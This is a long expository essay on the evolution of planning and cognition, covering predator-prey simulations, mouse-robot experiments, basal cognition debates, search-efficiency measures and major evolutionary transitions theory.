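Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, looked for surroundings in which comparing possible actions in advance helps. They simulated prey that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety while a predator chased it. The predator averaged 1.5 times the prey's speed. It pursued the prey three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise.

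Some of the prey planned. Before each move, they imagined their own possible moves and the predator's replies, up to 5,000 states in all. With four directions to choose from, this let them look about six moves ahead, while safety was at least fourteen moves away. Other prey acted from habit. They picked a route that had worked for the planners, preferring routes that had since worked for habit-driven prey too, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

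The simulations of open water used an empty grid, in which the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Planning further ahead improved survival more when the prey could see further. But the successful routes were simple and similar, mostly keeping to the edges, so habit did as well as planning at every visual range.

In the simulations of land, the prey could see the whole grid except where obstacles blocked the view. Mugan and MacIver generated 20 layouts at each of ten obstacle densities. With few obstacles or very many, prey that acted from habit again did as well as prey that planned. In between, with roughly 8% to 15% of the squares blocked, the planners survived significantly more often. They hid behind obstacles and lured the predator out of the way. When Mugan and MacIver limited the view in these layouts to five squares or fewer, the planners did no better than prey that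 acted from habit with a full view.

Vertebrates began to move onto land about 380 million years ago, and their visual range grew about a hundredfold. *A short natural history of mental time travels* explains that most things a fish can see are already within striking range, so its brain is built for very fast escapes. Mugan and MacIver estimate that open water has too little clutter to reward planning and coral reefs have too much, while savanna-like land, with patches of cover and open ground, has about the right amount. They suggest that the move to land was an important step in the evolution of planning.

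However, the prey that acted from habit were a weak comparison. A prey animal could respond to the predator's position without planning if it had a stored value for each move in each situation. An empty grid has 225 × 225 combinations of positions, or about 50,000. Learning them all would be slow and often fatal, but a short rule that covers most of them might evolve, such as keeping an obstacle between oneself and the predator. The simulations included no such prey. These simulations are good evidence that flexible behaviour is an advantage in patchy surroundings, but weaker evidence that it requires a world model.

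Mugan and MacIver also gave the planners a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator, and didn't count the resources that either would require. The results therefore don't show whether the benefits of a crude early model would have outweighed the resources it used. They do suggest that planning itself could have developed gradually. In moderate clutter, survival improved as the prey imagined more states. Prey that acted from habit in enclosed places, and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected open ground, survived about as often as prey that planned all the time. Animals could have begun by planning only in the few places where it mattered most.

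Living animals fit the proposal only in part. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet they show less evidence of planning than mammals and birds do. Mugan and MacIver suggest that larger brains and the faster nerve activity of warm-blooded animals may also be necessary. Among invertebrates, the best evidence of planning comes from jumping spiders and from cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses. Both have unusually sharp sight, as the proposal predicts, but cephalopods live in the sea. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* holds that complex cognition arose independently in vertebrates, molluscs and arthropods, so moving to land cannot have been the only route to it.

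Mugan and MacIver propose that being able to see farther on land favoured planning against an opponent that moves. Their proposal isn't about the first world models, since fish seem to have inner maps too. They think planning probably began in calmer situations, such as an early mammal finding its way by smell around a predator's den.

### Mice against a robot

The same laboratory has since tried a version of the chase with live animals. In *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity* (Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024), thirsty mice crossed an arena 2.34 metres wide to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at any that it got close to. Eight mice ran among obstacles laid out with a savanna-like mix of long and short views, and two ran in an open arena.

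The mice in the open arena ran fast along the walls, much like the simulated prey. With the robot present, those among the obstacles took slower, more varied routes averaging 420 centimetres. They also peeked round obstacles and seemed to lure the robot away from the water. After it had gone, they mostly went back to two routes along the walls, and the average fell to 340 centimetres. These results agree with the simulations, but two mice are very few for a comparison, and Lai and colleagues present the varied routes as material for studying planning rather than as proof of it.

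Planning fast enough to escape a robot is at least feasible for a mouse. In the earlier work by Espinosa and colleagues, two mice avoided the air puff in 86% of 230 runs. To do as well in simulation, a standard planning program had to examine 175,000 branches of possible futures before each move. This took far longer than the 0.15 seconds a mouse needs to cross one cell of the arena. A program that considered only routes between places where enclosed and open ground meet needed to examine only about 100 branches.

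But animals and programs with similar success rates can behave very differently. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) trained a program that learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. It escaped in about 80% of runs, compared with 86% for mice, but it went almost straight for the goal and never waited near the entrance, as mice did in about 28% of runs. The researchers then changed the training to weight captures more heavily and to penalise situations in which the choice of action made a large difference. The new version waited in about 32% of runs. The original program already had a model but never waited, so a mouse's waiting may be better evidence of caution than of planning.

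Recordings from the brain may separate the two better. *Hippocampal representations differentiate reactive and anticipatory responses during foraging under threat* reports that activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places, differed between rats' retreats when they reacted to a robot and when they anticipated it. An experimenter could also test the proposal about land by shortening the animals' view, perhaps with fog, without moving the obstacles. If Mugan and MacIver are right, mice in the fog should fall back on a few fixed routes and the robot should catch them more often.

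## The view that cognition runs through all life, and its critics, from 2006

Researchers who study planning usually start with animals that have brains and ask which other animals share the ability. In 2006 Pamela Lyon recommended working in the other direction. Sims explains in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that Lyon distinguished two approaches. An anthropogenic approach measures other organisms against human abilities such as believing and reasoning. A biogenic approach starts with how cognition keeps a living thing alive and works up from bacteria to people. Many who take the biogenic approach call their subject basal cognition, meaning the kinds of cognition that don't need a nervous system.

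These researchers generally assume, as Darwin did, that human cognition differs from that of simpler organisms only in degree. The assumption may be fruitful, but they need separate evidence that it is true.

### Memory in the ordinary sense

Lyon compares cognition with respiration. People presumably first wondered about their own breathing, but biologists followed the evidence to chemical reactions inside cells. Yeast has no lungs, yet nobody now denies that it respires. She thinks scientists should treat memory in the same way. She argues that an organism that kept no information about the past could not detect change. *E. coli* detects changes in concentration, so it must have a memory.

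Lyon lists eight capacities that bacteria share with animals: sensing, valuing, behaving, remembering, learning, anticipating, deciding and communicating. Valuing means treating a signal as good, bad or neutral given the organism's present state. In a bacterium, a chemical's value is implicit in how it affects the motors. Deciding means combining information from several sources, as a cell must when it meets an attractant and a repellent together. Lyon holds that these processes are cognitive, or at least that scientists typically call them cognitive "when studied in animals more like us".

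She also sets out a broad and a narrow sense of each term. Four of them matter most here:

| Capacity | Broad sense | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping information for any length of time | Keeping information that is independent of the present stimulus |
| Learning | Changing behaviour through experience | Conditioning, or changing the rules that govern behaviour |
| Anticipation | Acting as though one event will follow another | Forming expectations from past experience, and planning |
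| Motivation | Having goals that follow from the need to stay alive | Having goals that are explicit to the agent |

Bacteria have all four in the broad sense. The conditioning experiments on *Paramecium* and *Stentor* tested for learning in the narrow sense. A world model belongs with anticipation in the narrow sense, so one could accept everything Lyon says about bacteria and still think the step to world models is sharp.

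The comparison with respiration also has a weak point. Yeast and people respire in the same sense because they share a chemical process. Lyon suggests that the shared process in cognition could be signalling by kinases, the enzyme family that includes CaMKII. But kinases also control when a cell divides, and hardly anyone would call cell division cognitive.

### The size of a goal

The biologist Michael Levin thinks agency is a continuum, and he compares agents by the largest goals they can pursue. He calls the reach of these goals in space and time a cognitive light cone, after the light cone in physics, which is the region of space and time that an event can affect. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, he and Giovanni Pezzulo compare a bacterium, which tracks the sugar around it, with a person, who can buy sugar for a cake or work to stabilise food prices over the next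 century. They add that the cone has several dimensions, so a honeybee may pursue goals over a wide area but not far into the future.

However, a goal can be large without requiring much of a model. A thermostat that heated a cathedral for a hundred years would control a bigger space for longer than any rat could. Levin and Pezzulo could reply that the thermostat has only one goal and one way to achieve it, but that reply would distinguish agents mainly by the variety of their goals and methods, and very little by the size of their goals.

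Levin also treats a claim about something's mind as a practical, testable claim about which methods best predict and control it. A mechanic repairs a clock part by part, but a dog trainer can use rewards without knowing anything about neurons. His approach resembles Dennett's intentional stance but adds control to prediction.

His best example is a flatworm. A piece cut from the middle of one normally grows into a complete worm with one head. Levin's laboratory exposed worms to a chemical that changed the pattern of voltages across their tissues. The worms still looked normal, with one head, but pieces cut from them grew two heads, and so did pieces from later rounds of cutting. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, interpret the voltage pattern as a memory that represents the body the worm would build if injured.

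The experimenters changed the body plan without directing each cell, so treating the tissue as though it had a goal was useful. But a thermostat's dial in July also specifies a temperature that the room doesn't have and that the heating would maintain if the weather turned cold. Neither the dial nor the voltage pattern has to contain information about the results of different actions.

### Measuring a search

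Chis-Ciure and Levin also want a number that applies to every organism. They describe behaviour as a search through possible states for one that meets a goal, and compare the organism with a random search:

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

Here τ is the average time or energy needed to reach the goal, for a random search and for the organism. If *K* is 0, the organism does no better than chance, and each additional unit means it is ten times as efficient.

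Their first example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical signal. Suppose the source is 100 micrometres away, or about ten cell lengths. An amoeba that wandered at random would spread out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, and the time it needs is roughly the square of the distance divided by this rate:

$$\tau_{\text{blind}} \approx \frac{100^2}{40} = 250 \text{ minutes} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{100^2}{30} \approx 333 \text{ minutes}$$

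That is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient, and *K* is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula for a random walk gives half the blind time, which lowers *K* by 0.3.

Their second example gives a much higher *K*. Barium chloride destroys a flatworm's head, but after 37 days in the chemical the worm has a new head that tolerates it. The new head differs from a normal one in the activity of about 2,700 genes. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing the right ten of these, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 cells each tried one combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm takes 37 days, or about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so *K* is about 21.

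Almost all of this number comes from the assumption that the ten changes help only in combination. If each change instead helped a little by itself, and cells passed useful changes on, a random search would be much faster. With 100,000 cells trying 2,700 genes at random, each round would test every gene many times, and ten rounds would take under two weeks. Compared with that search, the worm would be slow and *K* would be negative. Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that *K* is only as good as the random search used as its baseline, and they see an advantage in making researchers state their assumptions.

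### Does a common scale show a common kind?

A grain of silt is a useful test of what *K* measures. A grain ten micrometres across sinks 100 micrometres through still water in about a second. By the same formula, the random jostling of water molecules alone would take more than two days to move it that far. This gives the grain a *K* above 5, and it beats the amoeba by a factor of about a thousand.

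Chis-Ciure and Levin would presumably say that silt has no goal. They follow William James, who defined intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means. If a shelf were in the way, a grain of silt would settle on it, while an amoeba might crawl round it. But the original calculation did not include the obstacle that brings out this difference. Measuring *K* repeatedly while adding obstacles that the organism had never met would be more informative.

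*K* also doesn't take into account how the organism finds its way. In the maze with two boxes, a rat with stored values and a rat with a full model both turned left at first, so they would have had the same *K*. They behaved differently only after the maze changed.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor objects for a different reason. She argues that biologists identify traits partly by their ancestry and by the parts that make them up. An engineer can measure the lift of bird and insect wings in the same units, but the wings evolved separately and from different parts. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that they tie each calculation to measured facts about a particular organism. This makes the numbers less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they measure a single trait.

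They suggest that evolution's major transitions look more like gains in search speed that build on one another than like leaps between kinds of representation. But a logarithmic scale tends to make any history look that way. The time needed to cross the Atlantic also fell in stages, even though aeroplanes and ships are different kinds of vehicle.

### Models that differ in depth

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed an account on which every self-maintaining system embodies a model. It begins with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, through which the inside and outside of a system influence each other. For a bacterium, this includes the receptors that register chemicals and the motors that move the cell. The account treats the states inside as beliefs about the states outside, and says that the system keeps a quantity called free energy low:

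$$F = \sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)} \;-\; \sum_s q(s)\ln p(o \mid s)$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability the model gives each outside state *s* before a sensation, *q*(*s*) is the belief afterwards, and *p*(*o* | *s*) is the probability the model gives the sensation *o* in that state. The first sum grows with the change in belief, and the second favours beliefs that explain the sensation.

Suppose a cell's model gives even odds that it is swimming towards food or away from it. In the model, the probability of a rise in concentration is 80% if the cell is swimming towards food and 20% if it is swimming away. The cell then senses a rise. *F* is 0.92 if the cell stays at even odds, and also if it becomes certain that it is swimming towards food. *F* is lowest, at 0.69, if the cell's belief that it is swimming towards food rises to 80%, the probability given by Bayes' rule.

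A system can also lower free energy by acting. If concentrations usually rise in a bacterium's model, a fall is surprising, and the cell can tumble until its sensations fit the model again. The account thus describes a goal as something the organism expects.

The continuum of models in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* is based on this account. A bacterium's model only has to support the choice between running and tumbling, while people can use theirs to imagine events distant in time or space. At the simple end, Pezzulo and Levin prefer to say that an organism "is" a model, because its body and behaviour fit its surroundings without any separate part representing them. For example, the shape of a fish fits the way water flows, but the fish can't use its shape to predict what would happen if it swam elsewhere.

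The figures 0.8 and 0.2 in the example need not correspond to anything in the cell. A theorist could choose them to make the equation match the cell's behaviour, just as an observer can attribute beliefs to a thermostat. López-Díaz and Gershenson object that descriptions of this kind may also fit pendulums, candles and power grids.

Pezzulo and Levin allow that the model may only describe the organism, but say it can also be a claim about how the organism works inside, which then needs evidence. One test would be to keep cells where a rise in concentration is a poor guide to food. A cell that stores and revises an estimate of the signal's reliability should gradually respond less to a rise. If the response never changes within a cell's lifetime, the estimate is either fixed in the cell's make-up or exists only in the theorist's equation. One formula covering both bacteria and people cannot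 settle this, because a theorist can apply it whether or not the organism contains the model.

### Where Adams and Fulda draw the line

In 2018 the philosopher Fred Adams argued that bacteria and plants have no cognition. According to Sims, Adams holds that cognition requires states with conceptual content, and regards behaviour without them as a hardwired response to the senses. Such a state must represent something under a particular description, and it must be able to misrepresent it. For example, someone can believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens, the same man, did. A bacterium doesn't seem to represent aspartate under one description rather than another. Ortin reports in *The Philosophy Of Plant Cognition* that Adams compared plants to garage doors.

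In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plants behave like animals in many ways. They say Adams holds that plants and bacteria respond inflexibly to the here and now. This is only half right for *E. coli*, which responds to the last several seconds as well as to the present, although its rule for responding seems to be fixed.

Sims accepts that cognition requires states that are about something, but he doesn't think their content must be conceptual, since cognitive scientists study plenty of behaviour that doesn't involve concepts. He proposes a continuum based on how far into the future a state's content reaches. The weak end consists of the processes by which a cell prepares for what it is about to encounter, and the strong end consists of concepts that a person can use when the things they refer to are absent.

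How far ahead an organism prepares is a poor guide to the difference between these ends. When *E. coli* gets warm, it turns down its genes for using oxygen, which prepares it for conditions that may be many minutes away. A rat at a junction may look only a few seconds ahead, but it still seems to have more of what Sims cares about, because it can use what it knows for different purposes.

Adams's line is also in a different place from the line around world models. A rat can have information about a maze that may be false, and can use it to find food or water. It is much harder to tell whether the rat has a concept of water. The rat could have a world model and still fail Adams's test, so even a sharp line around conceptual thought would not show that the step to world models was sharp.

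Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that bacteria are agents without being either mere machines or thinkers. He defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, which are opportunities for action that the surroundings offer, such as a food gradient that a bacterium can follow to reach more food. Agency in this sense comes in degrees, and Fulda holds that bacteria have some of it because their behaviour is too adaptive for a mere machine. But he doesn't consider them cognitive, because they lack an open-ended ability to respond to reasons.

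A person about to cross a frozen lake might turn back after hearing a crack, reading a sign or remembering that yesterday was warm. No fixed list covers everything that could count as a reason. A bacterium can respond only to the fixed set of things its receptors detect. The rat is in between, since it can take account of an empty box but not of a written warning. Fulda's view therefore allows agency to be gradual while cognition starts later, though "open-ended" may itself be a matter of degree.

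### Does a concept that covers all life explain anything?

Critics also object that if every organism is cognitive, calling one cognitive is uninformative. Sims answers that even if all organisms have cognition, not everything they do is cognitive. People have cognition, for example, but the jerk of a knee when a doctor taps it isn't cognitive, so the word still distinguishes some of what people do from the rest.

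A concept can also be useful even if it applies to every organism. All living things have a metabolism, and biologists use it to explain a great deal. But to explain why a hummingbird starves faster than a snake, they need to know how fast each uses energy, not just that both have a metabolism. Similarly, saying that rats and bacteria both have cognition doesn't explain why a rat takes a detour and a bacterium doesn't. The explanation has to include something that the rat has more of or that the bacterium lacks.

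Levin defends the concept on the grounds that it leads to discoveries. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, suggests more modestly that viewing plants as cognitive may be useful mainly for guiding research on particular abilities. That seems right, but an idea can lead to a discovery without being true. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a daydream about a snake biting its tail.

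### A space of several dimensions

Two proposals from 2026 try to replace the single continuum. *Cognition spaces*, by Ricard Solé and colleagues including Levin, places systems in three separate spaces. The first, for systems without nervous systems, has axes for spatial complexity, computational complexity and the role of development. The second, for systems with neurons and for artificial agents, has axes for agency, computational complexity and interaction between agents. The third is for people paired with AI systems.

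Solé and colleagues find clusters separated by large gaps rather than a smooth spread. In the second space, for example, artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. The researchers attribute the gaps to physical limits, accidents of evolution and what engineers have so far tried to build.

But they placed the systems by judgement, and the distances have no units, so someone could redraw the space with narrower gaps without contradicting any measurement. The bacterium is in the first space and animals with brains are in the second, and the two spaces have only computational complexity in common. The proposal gives good reasons to doubt that these systems form a single ladder, but it can't show how far apart the bacterium and the rat are.

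Solé and colleagues do offer a formula for one of the axes. Let *V* be how far a system is from breaking down, and let *J* be the total of *V* that it can expect over a period *T* if it follows policy π. Agency is then how strongly *J* depends on the policy:

$$J(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[\int_0^T V\,dt\Big], \qquad A = \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\right|$$

By this formula, a bacterium in a dish with food at one end has some agency, because it does better if it swims the right way. If someone moved the cell to a dish with plenty of food everywhere, how it swims would make no difference and *A* would fall to zero, although nothing inside the cell had changed. The formula measures how much a system's behavior affects how well it does, so a creature that follows a fixed rule could score as high as one that plans.

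### A threshold for agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson look for conditions that a system either meets or doesn't. A system is autonomous if it rebuilds the parts and boundaries that keep it going. It is goal-directed if its organisation favours its own survival. It is an agent if an organisation that it produces and maintains leads it to act in light of what may happen. It is open-ended if it can also change which things matter to it and what it can do about them. They warn that these conditions aren't successive stages of evolution, and that a system may meet some without the others.

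They exclude the thermostat because a designer chose its sensor, heater and target. Their threshold for agency therefore differs from a threshold for world models. A modern thermostat might predict how fast the house will warm and turn on the heating before a cold night. It would then have information about the outcomes of its actions, but it still wouldn't be an agent by their standard. A bacterium comes closer to being an agent because it builds its own receptors and motors, although it has no world model.

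*A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) counts a system as an agent if it organises information from its surroundings in a way that guides its next interactions. Above this low threshold, agency comes in degrees. A system of four electrons might qualify as an agent, and whether an atom can qualify depends on whether one regards it as a single thing or as several parts. The bacterium and the rat are both far above the threshold.

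López-Díaz and Gershenson's proposal is easier to test because they specify an experiment. A researcher first uses an organism's present surroundings and reactions to predict how well it will fare, then adds an internal variable to see how much the predictions improve. Next, the researcher disrupts that variable and measures how much the organism's ability to act for its future survival declines, compared with the decline caused by equally harmful damage elsewhere. Evidence of anticipation requires both better predictions and a decline in that ability.

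*E. coli* might well pass this test, because the methylation of its receptors helps to show whether the cell is moving towards food, and disrupting methylation makes the cell worse at getting there. López-Díaz and Gershenson also describe a stricter test, in which the internal variable must help to predict what the organism does even when the researcher already knows the relevant history. Methylation would add little to that prediction, because it mostly reflects recent concentrations of chemicals around the cell. But a rat's mental map also comes from its history, so a researcher who knew everything the rat had experienced might gain little from the map either.

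One could tell the two apart by changing what the organism needs. Damaging a rat's map should impair its search for water as well as food, whereas a bacterium's record of serine should help little once the cell needs something else.

### Which disputes are about words

*Rethinking the Problem of Cognition* points out that cognitive scientists largely agree on which topics belong to their field, such as memory and perception, but not on what cognition is. Much of the disagreement over bacteria is also about what cognition is, just as the philosophers disagree about what representation is. Lyon leaves it to the scientific community to decide whether to call bacterial behaviour cognitive.

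Conditioning in a single cell would, however, count against Adams's claim that simple organisms are hardwired. He could still deny that the cell had concepts, but he would have to give up the comparison with a garage door.

Levin's practical test could also count against his view. Suppose one team tries to make bacteria avoid a harmless chemical by repeatedly pairing it with a mild poison, while another alters the proteins that steer the cells. Both teams would have to finish within one generation, so that natural selection could not produce the change. If training never succeeded, by Levin's standard the methods of animal psychology would not apply to this behaviour, and the bacterium would belong nearer the thermostat.

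An experimenter could test an amoeba for a world model in a forked channel with one branch closed at the far end. The experimenter would put the same attractant in both branches, let the amoeba explore the closed one, and then move it to the start of a new, identical channel so that it could not follow its own trail. An amoeba that only follows gradients would enter the closed branch as often as before. If the amoeba instead chose the open branch more often, whichever side that branch was on during training, it would have kept some information about where a turn leads.

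## What would count as an evolutionary transition in cognition, from 2010

Even if the bacterium and the rat belong on one continuum, some changes between them may have mattered more than others because of what could evolve afterwards. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a way to identify such changes across the history of life. They called them major transitions, and their examples include the joining of separate genes into chromosomes and the origins of complex cells and multicellular bodies. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) see no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they do. They suggest that where complexity has increased, the cause may be a series of changes in how organisms store and transmit information.

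### What makes a transition major

Many of these transitions also created new units of reproduction. Mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that reproduced on their own, but they can now reproduce only inside a cell. The last of the eight transitions, the origin of human language, does not fit this pattern, because people still reproduce as individuals. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) reports that critics have objected to the list's lack of unity. When Szathmáry revised the theory in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), he shortened the list by two but still included both changes in information and changes in individuality.

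Two more criteria concern what happens after a transition. Barron and colleagues emphasise evolvability, and chromosomes illustrate it. Genes on the same chromosome replicate at the same time, which reduces conflict between them, and this advantage alone could have made chromosomes spread. Organisms with chromosomes could later evolve gene networks that separate replicators could not have formed. A major transition should also be hard to reverse. Most mitochondrial genes have moved to the cell nucleus, so mitochondria are unlikely to live independently again.

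A rat with a world model reproduces the same way as one without, so the criterion of reproduction excludes world models. The criterion of information is more promising for minds. In *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, Jablonka and Lamb (2006) argue that the nervous system should count as a major transition because it changed how information passes between cells and eventually allowed animals to pass on learned behaviour. According to Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Szathmáry has since suggested that he and Maynard Smith had considered adding it to their list. But a rat's map of a maze is normally lost when the rat dies, so a world model can store information in a new way without transmitting it. The remaining criteria that might apply to world models are evolvability and difficulty of reversal.

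Neither of these requires a sudden change. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* (2022) treats major transitions as phase transitions in the physical sense, like water freezing, but it also treats every beneficial mutation that spreads through a whole population as a small phase transition. This kind of sharpness therefore can't be what makes a transition major.

### Learning without a fixed limit

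In 2010 Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed that associative learning helped cause the Cambrian explosion, a rapid diversification of animals that began about 540 million years ago. In their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, they argued that unlimited associative learning, an advanced form, is a sign that an animal is conscious. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka set out the theory's main claims and predictions in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (2020).

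Birch and colleagues take their method from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is but largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism, growth and reproduction, that would together be enough for it. Gánti looked for one property that requires all of them, and chose the capacity to produce lineages that vary in an open-ended way. A scientist who finds this property can infer that the transition to life is complete without first defining life. Birch and colleagues call such a property a transition marker.

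Birch and colleagues list eight capacities that they claim are together enough for consciousness in a living thing, though they don't claim that any of them is necessary. An animal with all eight makes information available throughout its brain, binds features into objects, attends to some things and ignores others, represents the world and its own body, and integrates information over time. It also evaluates what it encounters, acts through a body, and distinguishes itself from its surroundings.

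Their proposed marker is associative learning with five features:

- **Compound stimuli.** The animal can learn about a pattern of features, such as a black and yellow object that buzzes.
- **Novel stimuli.** The pattern can be one that triggers no reflex and has never meant anything to the animal.
- **Second-order conditioning.** Once a tone predicts food, the animal can learn to respond to a light that predicts the tone.
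- **Trace conditioning.** The animal can connect a signal with an outcome even if the signal stops some time before the outcome begins.
- **Revaluation.** The animal adjusts quickly when an outcome becomes better or worse, as rats do when an experimenter spoils their food.

"Unlimited" means that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations open to it. If an animal can distinguish five versions of each of ten features, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, possible compounds. If any compound can become a signal for any other, there are about 95 trillion possible links. At one link a second, the animal would need three million years to learn them all.

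Birch and colleagues expect the five abilities to occur together because each is of limited use alone. An animal in the wild often sees only part of a pattern, such as a tail behind a bush, and has to fill in the rest. If the whole pattern already predicts danger, learning to respond to the part is a kind of second-order conditioning. To compare two patterns seen one after the other, the animal has to hold the first in memory. This also helps it bridge the gap between cue and outcome in trace conditioning. A predator can suddenly appear at a safe feeding place, so detailed associations are of little use to an animal that can't revise their value.

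An animal with all five abilities would have at least a small world model. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, hold that such an animal represents which outcomes follow from its actions and treats those outcomes as goals. But it need not have a full model. In the earlier two-box maze, a rat that stored only its expected visits coped when one box was empty and failed only after the corridors changed. None of the five abilities clearly requires an animal to cope with changed connections between places. Jablonka and Ginsburg put imagination, which includes planning for the future, at a later stage that they associate with birds and mammals.

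### Testing the proposal

Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their close relatives have unlimited associative learning, which would mean it evolved three times. The evidence is piecemeal. Honeybees can learn about new compound visual patterns and show second-order conditioning with smells, but the two abilities might use separate mechanisms. As of 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment, even in rats, that had combined second-order conditioning, a time gap and compound stimuli in one task.

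If the five abilities share machinery, damage that impairs one should impair the others. Injury to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so the theory predicts that it will also impair second-order conditioning and learning about new compounds. The abilities should also tend to develop together in a young animal, and a species that has one of them should be more likely to have the rest.

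Only people can report what they experience, so tests of the link with consciousness have to start with them. If an experimenter flashes a picture and immediately covers it with another, people may report not seeing the first. The theory predicts that they may still learn simple associations with the hidden picture, but not if there is a gap between the picture and the outcome, or if the picture is a new combination of features. The same should hold for people with blindsight, who can respond to objects in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing.

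*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2020), Birch's review of the 2019 book, raises a difficulty for this prediction. People can learn to fear things they don't consciously perceive, so it matters how sophisticated unconscious learning can be. A clear case of trace conditioning with a picture the person doesn't consciously see would count heavily against the theory.

*Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) objects that nobody has shown that any such learning requires feeling. It cites octopuses that learned from electric shocks not to attack a red ball but kept approaching white ones. Researchers who studied the neurons involved found that a simple model, in which signals pass in one direction from the senses to the muscles, was enough to explain the learning. But the balls had the same shape, so an octopus could tell them apart by brightness alone. This experiment is therefore weak evidence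 for unlimited associative learning, and the objection doesn't show that an animal could have all five abilities without feeling anything.

Other critics hold higher-order theories of consciousness, on which a mental state is conscious only if the animal also represents that state, so a bee could have all five abilities and no experience. Birch and colleagues reply that there is no convincing evidence for this extra requirement. Critics who think that all living things are conscious object that the theory puts the start of consciousness much too late. Birch and colleagues can accommodate this view more easily, because they offer the marker only as evidence for consciousness and draw no conclusion from its absence. They also restrict the marker to abilities that evolved. An AI system might learn in this way without the eight capacities, but it would owe its existence to conscious designers,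 much as a virus depends on living cells.

Unlimited associative learning plausibly changed what could evolve. Jablonka and Ginsburg point to the giant prickly stick insect, whose young resemble ants and whose adults resemble crumpled leaves. Such detailed disguises could evolve only if other animals noticed whole patterns and caught the less convincing insects. This is good evidence that perceiving whole patterns affected the evolution of other species. It is weaker evidence that learning or consciousness did, because a predator with an inherited ability to recognise the same patterns would have had the same effect on its prey.

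The marker doesn't give consciousness a sharp beginning. Schwitzgebel asks exactly how flexible the learning must be and how long a memory must last, and Birch and colleagues accept that the boundary is vague. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities*, argue that the abilities could evolve gradually as selection adjusts how a brain combines elements into larger chunks and links those chunks. On their account, animals could evolve from learning about single features to learning about elaborate patterns through many small adjustments to one mechanism.

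### Five ways to build a brain

Barron and colleagues doubt that any list of abilities, including Ginsburg and Jablonka's stages and Dennett's four kinds of creature, can identify the major transitions in cognition. Researchers don't agree on which abilities are basic, and they may pick the ones that seem important to humans. Barron and colleagues also argue that if a new ability was useful at once, ordinary natural selection explains it and there is no need to call it a major transition. If it became useful only to later descendants, natural selection couldn't have favored it for those later benefits, so they can't explain why it evolved.

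An ability could be immediately useful and also make further abilities possible, so the dilemma isn't decisive. Barron and colleagues' own solution takes this form, proposing that lineages changed the structure of their nervous systems to do old tasks more efficiently, and that the new structure happened to allow other abilities to evolve. Their proposal is distinctive because it concerns the brain's architecture, meaning its basic operations, its memory and the paths that information takes through it.

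| Architecture | Examples | Path of information | What could then evolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra, jellyfish | Local links between sensors and muscles, without a brain | Separate networks for different movements |
| Centralised | Flatworms, roundworms | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Learning that combines several senses; control of complex bodies |
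| Recurrent | Insects | Loops through which later stages affect earlier ones | Working memory, selective attention, simple prediction of an action's results |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Several looped systems that work on the same information in parallel | Detailed prediction over several timescales |
| Reflective | Humans | Paths that the brain can itself represent and change | Symbolic language and learning from instructions |

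Nerves speed up signalling in a large body. A small molecule can diffuse across a cell 10 micrometres wide in about a twentieth of a second, but would take about 14 hours to diffuse across a centimetre. A network of neurons carries signals that far almost at once. Once an animal has such a network, parts of it can specialise. The hydra, a small relative of jellyfish, has three networks that don't overlap: one makes it narrower, one pulls it into a ball, and one stretches it out in response to light.

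A brain saves connections. If an animal has *n* sense organs and links every pair directly, it needs

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

links, which is 45 for ten organs. If each organ connects only to a central brain, ten links are enough, and an eleventh organ adds one link instead of ten. The drawback is that damage to the centre can disable the whole animal.

Loops reduce the number of neurons a brain needs. Suppose a task requires ten rounds of processing, and each round requires 1,000 neurons. A brain in which signals pass only forwards needs 10,000 neurons, while a brain that sends its output back through the same neurons needs only 1,000. Looping takes more time, and recurrent networks are harder to train, so loops are an advantage only where saving neurons outweighs these drawbacks.

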